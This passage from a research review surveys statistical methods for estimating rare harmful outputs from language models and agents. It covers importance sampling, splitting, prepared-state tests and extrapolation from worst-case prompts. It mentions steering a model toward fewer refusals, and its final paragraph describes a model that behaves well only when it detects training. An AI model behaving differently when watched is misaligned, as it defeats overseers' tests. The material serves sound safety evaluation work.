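A poor guide thus made the method several times less efficient than plain sampling, though it caused no bias. The last row shows the best of three such guides in the main comparison, and the other two had efficiencies of 2.02 and 1.01. Even with the best guide, the estimates from single runs varied by more than their average, so one run would not be a reliable check.

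Splitting lets a tester reuse the samples if the definition of harm changes. For another opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling. Two methods that had concentrated on the original harm then underestimated the new probability by about 60%, while most versions of splitting were within about 2%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a related method that steps through increasingly severe behaviours and collects example prompts and responses at each level. For an agent that uses tools, splitting would also require saving and restoring its files, accounts and the rest of its environment.

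### Forty clean runs from prepared states

Some tests of dangerous capabilities start an agent from prepared states, one for each step of a harmful task. Failure here means that the agent completes the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses what can be concluded from such a test if the agent never completes any step.

One example comes from tests of two early Gemini models on a task with four steps. Each model made ten attempts at each step and failed all forty. If the attempts are independent, the chance of completing all four steps in one run is at most 0.00006, with 97.5% confidence. Supporting the same bound by testing complete runs would take about 61,000 runs without a success.

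If the agent has to start over after a failed attempt, the record supports a total risk below 1% for up to 185 attempts at single steps in deployment. It supports that for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress, because the agent can then retry each step until it succeeds.

The saving relies on assumptions that the test doesn't check. One is that the agent is no more likely to complete a step in real use than from the prepared states, whatever has happened before. A cause shared by several steps would break this assumption. Suppose one deployment in 1,000 has a leaked administrator password that makes every step easy, and the steps are otherwise impossible. Each of the four steps then succeeds with probability 0.001. Multiplying these probabilities gives one in a trillion, but the true risk is one in 1,000. The agent might also find a route that skips the steps. Yanambaka Venkata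 and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates from separate steps can understate success on the whole task.

### Rare harmful responses from language models

Importance sampling can use a deliberately unsafe version of a model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sample responses from this unsafe version and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they can also blend the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original model after the first few tokens.

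Plain sampling shows why such estimates are needed. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When 10,000 responses to each request were sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 samples with 10 to 20 times fewer, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples.

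This comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because 10,000 samples are too few to measure a probability far below 0.0001, and the researchers left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful response. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 was 0.0000009, but 0.19 for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A low risk for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that similar prompts are also low-risk.

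The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single responses. For a conversation, they propose simulating the user and multiplying the importance weights across turns. The estimate would depend on how realistic the simulated user is, and the importance weights would vary more than for a single response.

### Estimating from a model's internals

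All the methods so far have to produce a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for one that doesn't. They studied transformers with one, two and four layers, and asked how often random text of a given kind would make a particular token the model's top choice. Using about 4.3 billion samples, they measured true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

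One method records the activations just before the output layer for n inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token. With 65,000 inputs, that is about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

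It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which used the model's gradients to search for inputs that produce the token. Wu and Hilton still see promise in using the model's internals, because searching for inputs is sometimes hopeless. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

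Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the independence assumption with splitting among the activations. They fitted a distribution to the observed activations, then moved through levels progressively closer to producing the token. The estimate is only as good as the fitted distribution. On models of the same sizes, their method was less biased than Wu and Hilton's with one and four layers and about as good with two. But when the score penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

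These experiments involve one token from a small model, whereas an agent's failure can take hundreds of actions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the study of rare events in language models "still in its infancy".

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A developer can test thousands of prompts before release, but users will send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst of the tested prompts to predict how bad the worst of those millions will be. They measure the probability, however small, that each test prompt produces the harmful output. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then extend the line to forecast the highest score among a larger number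 of prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. The worst prompt in 100,000 should have a probability of about 0.0004.

Jones and colleagues tried this with prompts asking several Claude models how to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst prompt, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts. To keep costs down, most experiments measured the probability of one specific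 harmful text rather than of harmful answers in general. Angell and colleagues later showed that their estimates of harmful answers can support similar forecasts.

The extrapolation assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the straight line continues. The line is based on only ten points, and attackers who adapt to the model can send kinds of prompts that the test set doesn't contain.

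### What each check can reveal

If a check and a critic disagree about the risk from the starting state, the tester can look for the cause by repeating the check from later states. If the critic is right about Exposed but wrong about Elevated, the error arose between the two, perhaps from a wrong transition probability or an unfinished update. Bellman calibration can help locate such an error with little compute, but a critic with no failures in its data can pass this test even if its estimates are wrong.

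| Check | Errors of a bootstrapped critic that it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting episodes | Any cause of a wrong average risk, if the risk is large enough | Risks below about 3/n, and errors that cancel between states |
| Importance sampling | Wrong solutions, discounting, accumulated errors, divergence and selection bias | Dangers that the sampling rarely reaches |
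| Splitting | The same errors, and histories wrongly treated as one state | Failures that give no sign of progress until they happen |
| Clean runs from prepared states | A single step whose risk the critic greatly overestimates | Shared causes and routes that skip the steps |
| Estimates from internals | A risk of zero given to an output nobody has observed | Harm that takes many steps, and dependence between activations |
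| Extrapolation | Risk that is too low because the tests were small | New kinds of prompts or tasks |

Some harms can't be included in any of these tests. A tester can use a sandbox to check whether a script deletes records, but not whether a forged message would persuade a real employee to transfer money. As with the clean-up script, the tester can count each such message as a failure, which gives an upper limit on the harm from this route. This doesn't work for routes that nobody has thought of, because the tester has no event to count.

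A test can also fail because the agent behaves differently while being tested. Wu and Hilton discuss how a model could look for clues about whether it is in training, and behave well only in training. They suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some small probability to anything the model could meet in deployment. Finding the rare inputs on which such a model would misbehave could be very hard, which is one reason Wu and Hilton are interested in methods that don't need to find them.
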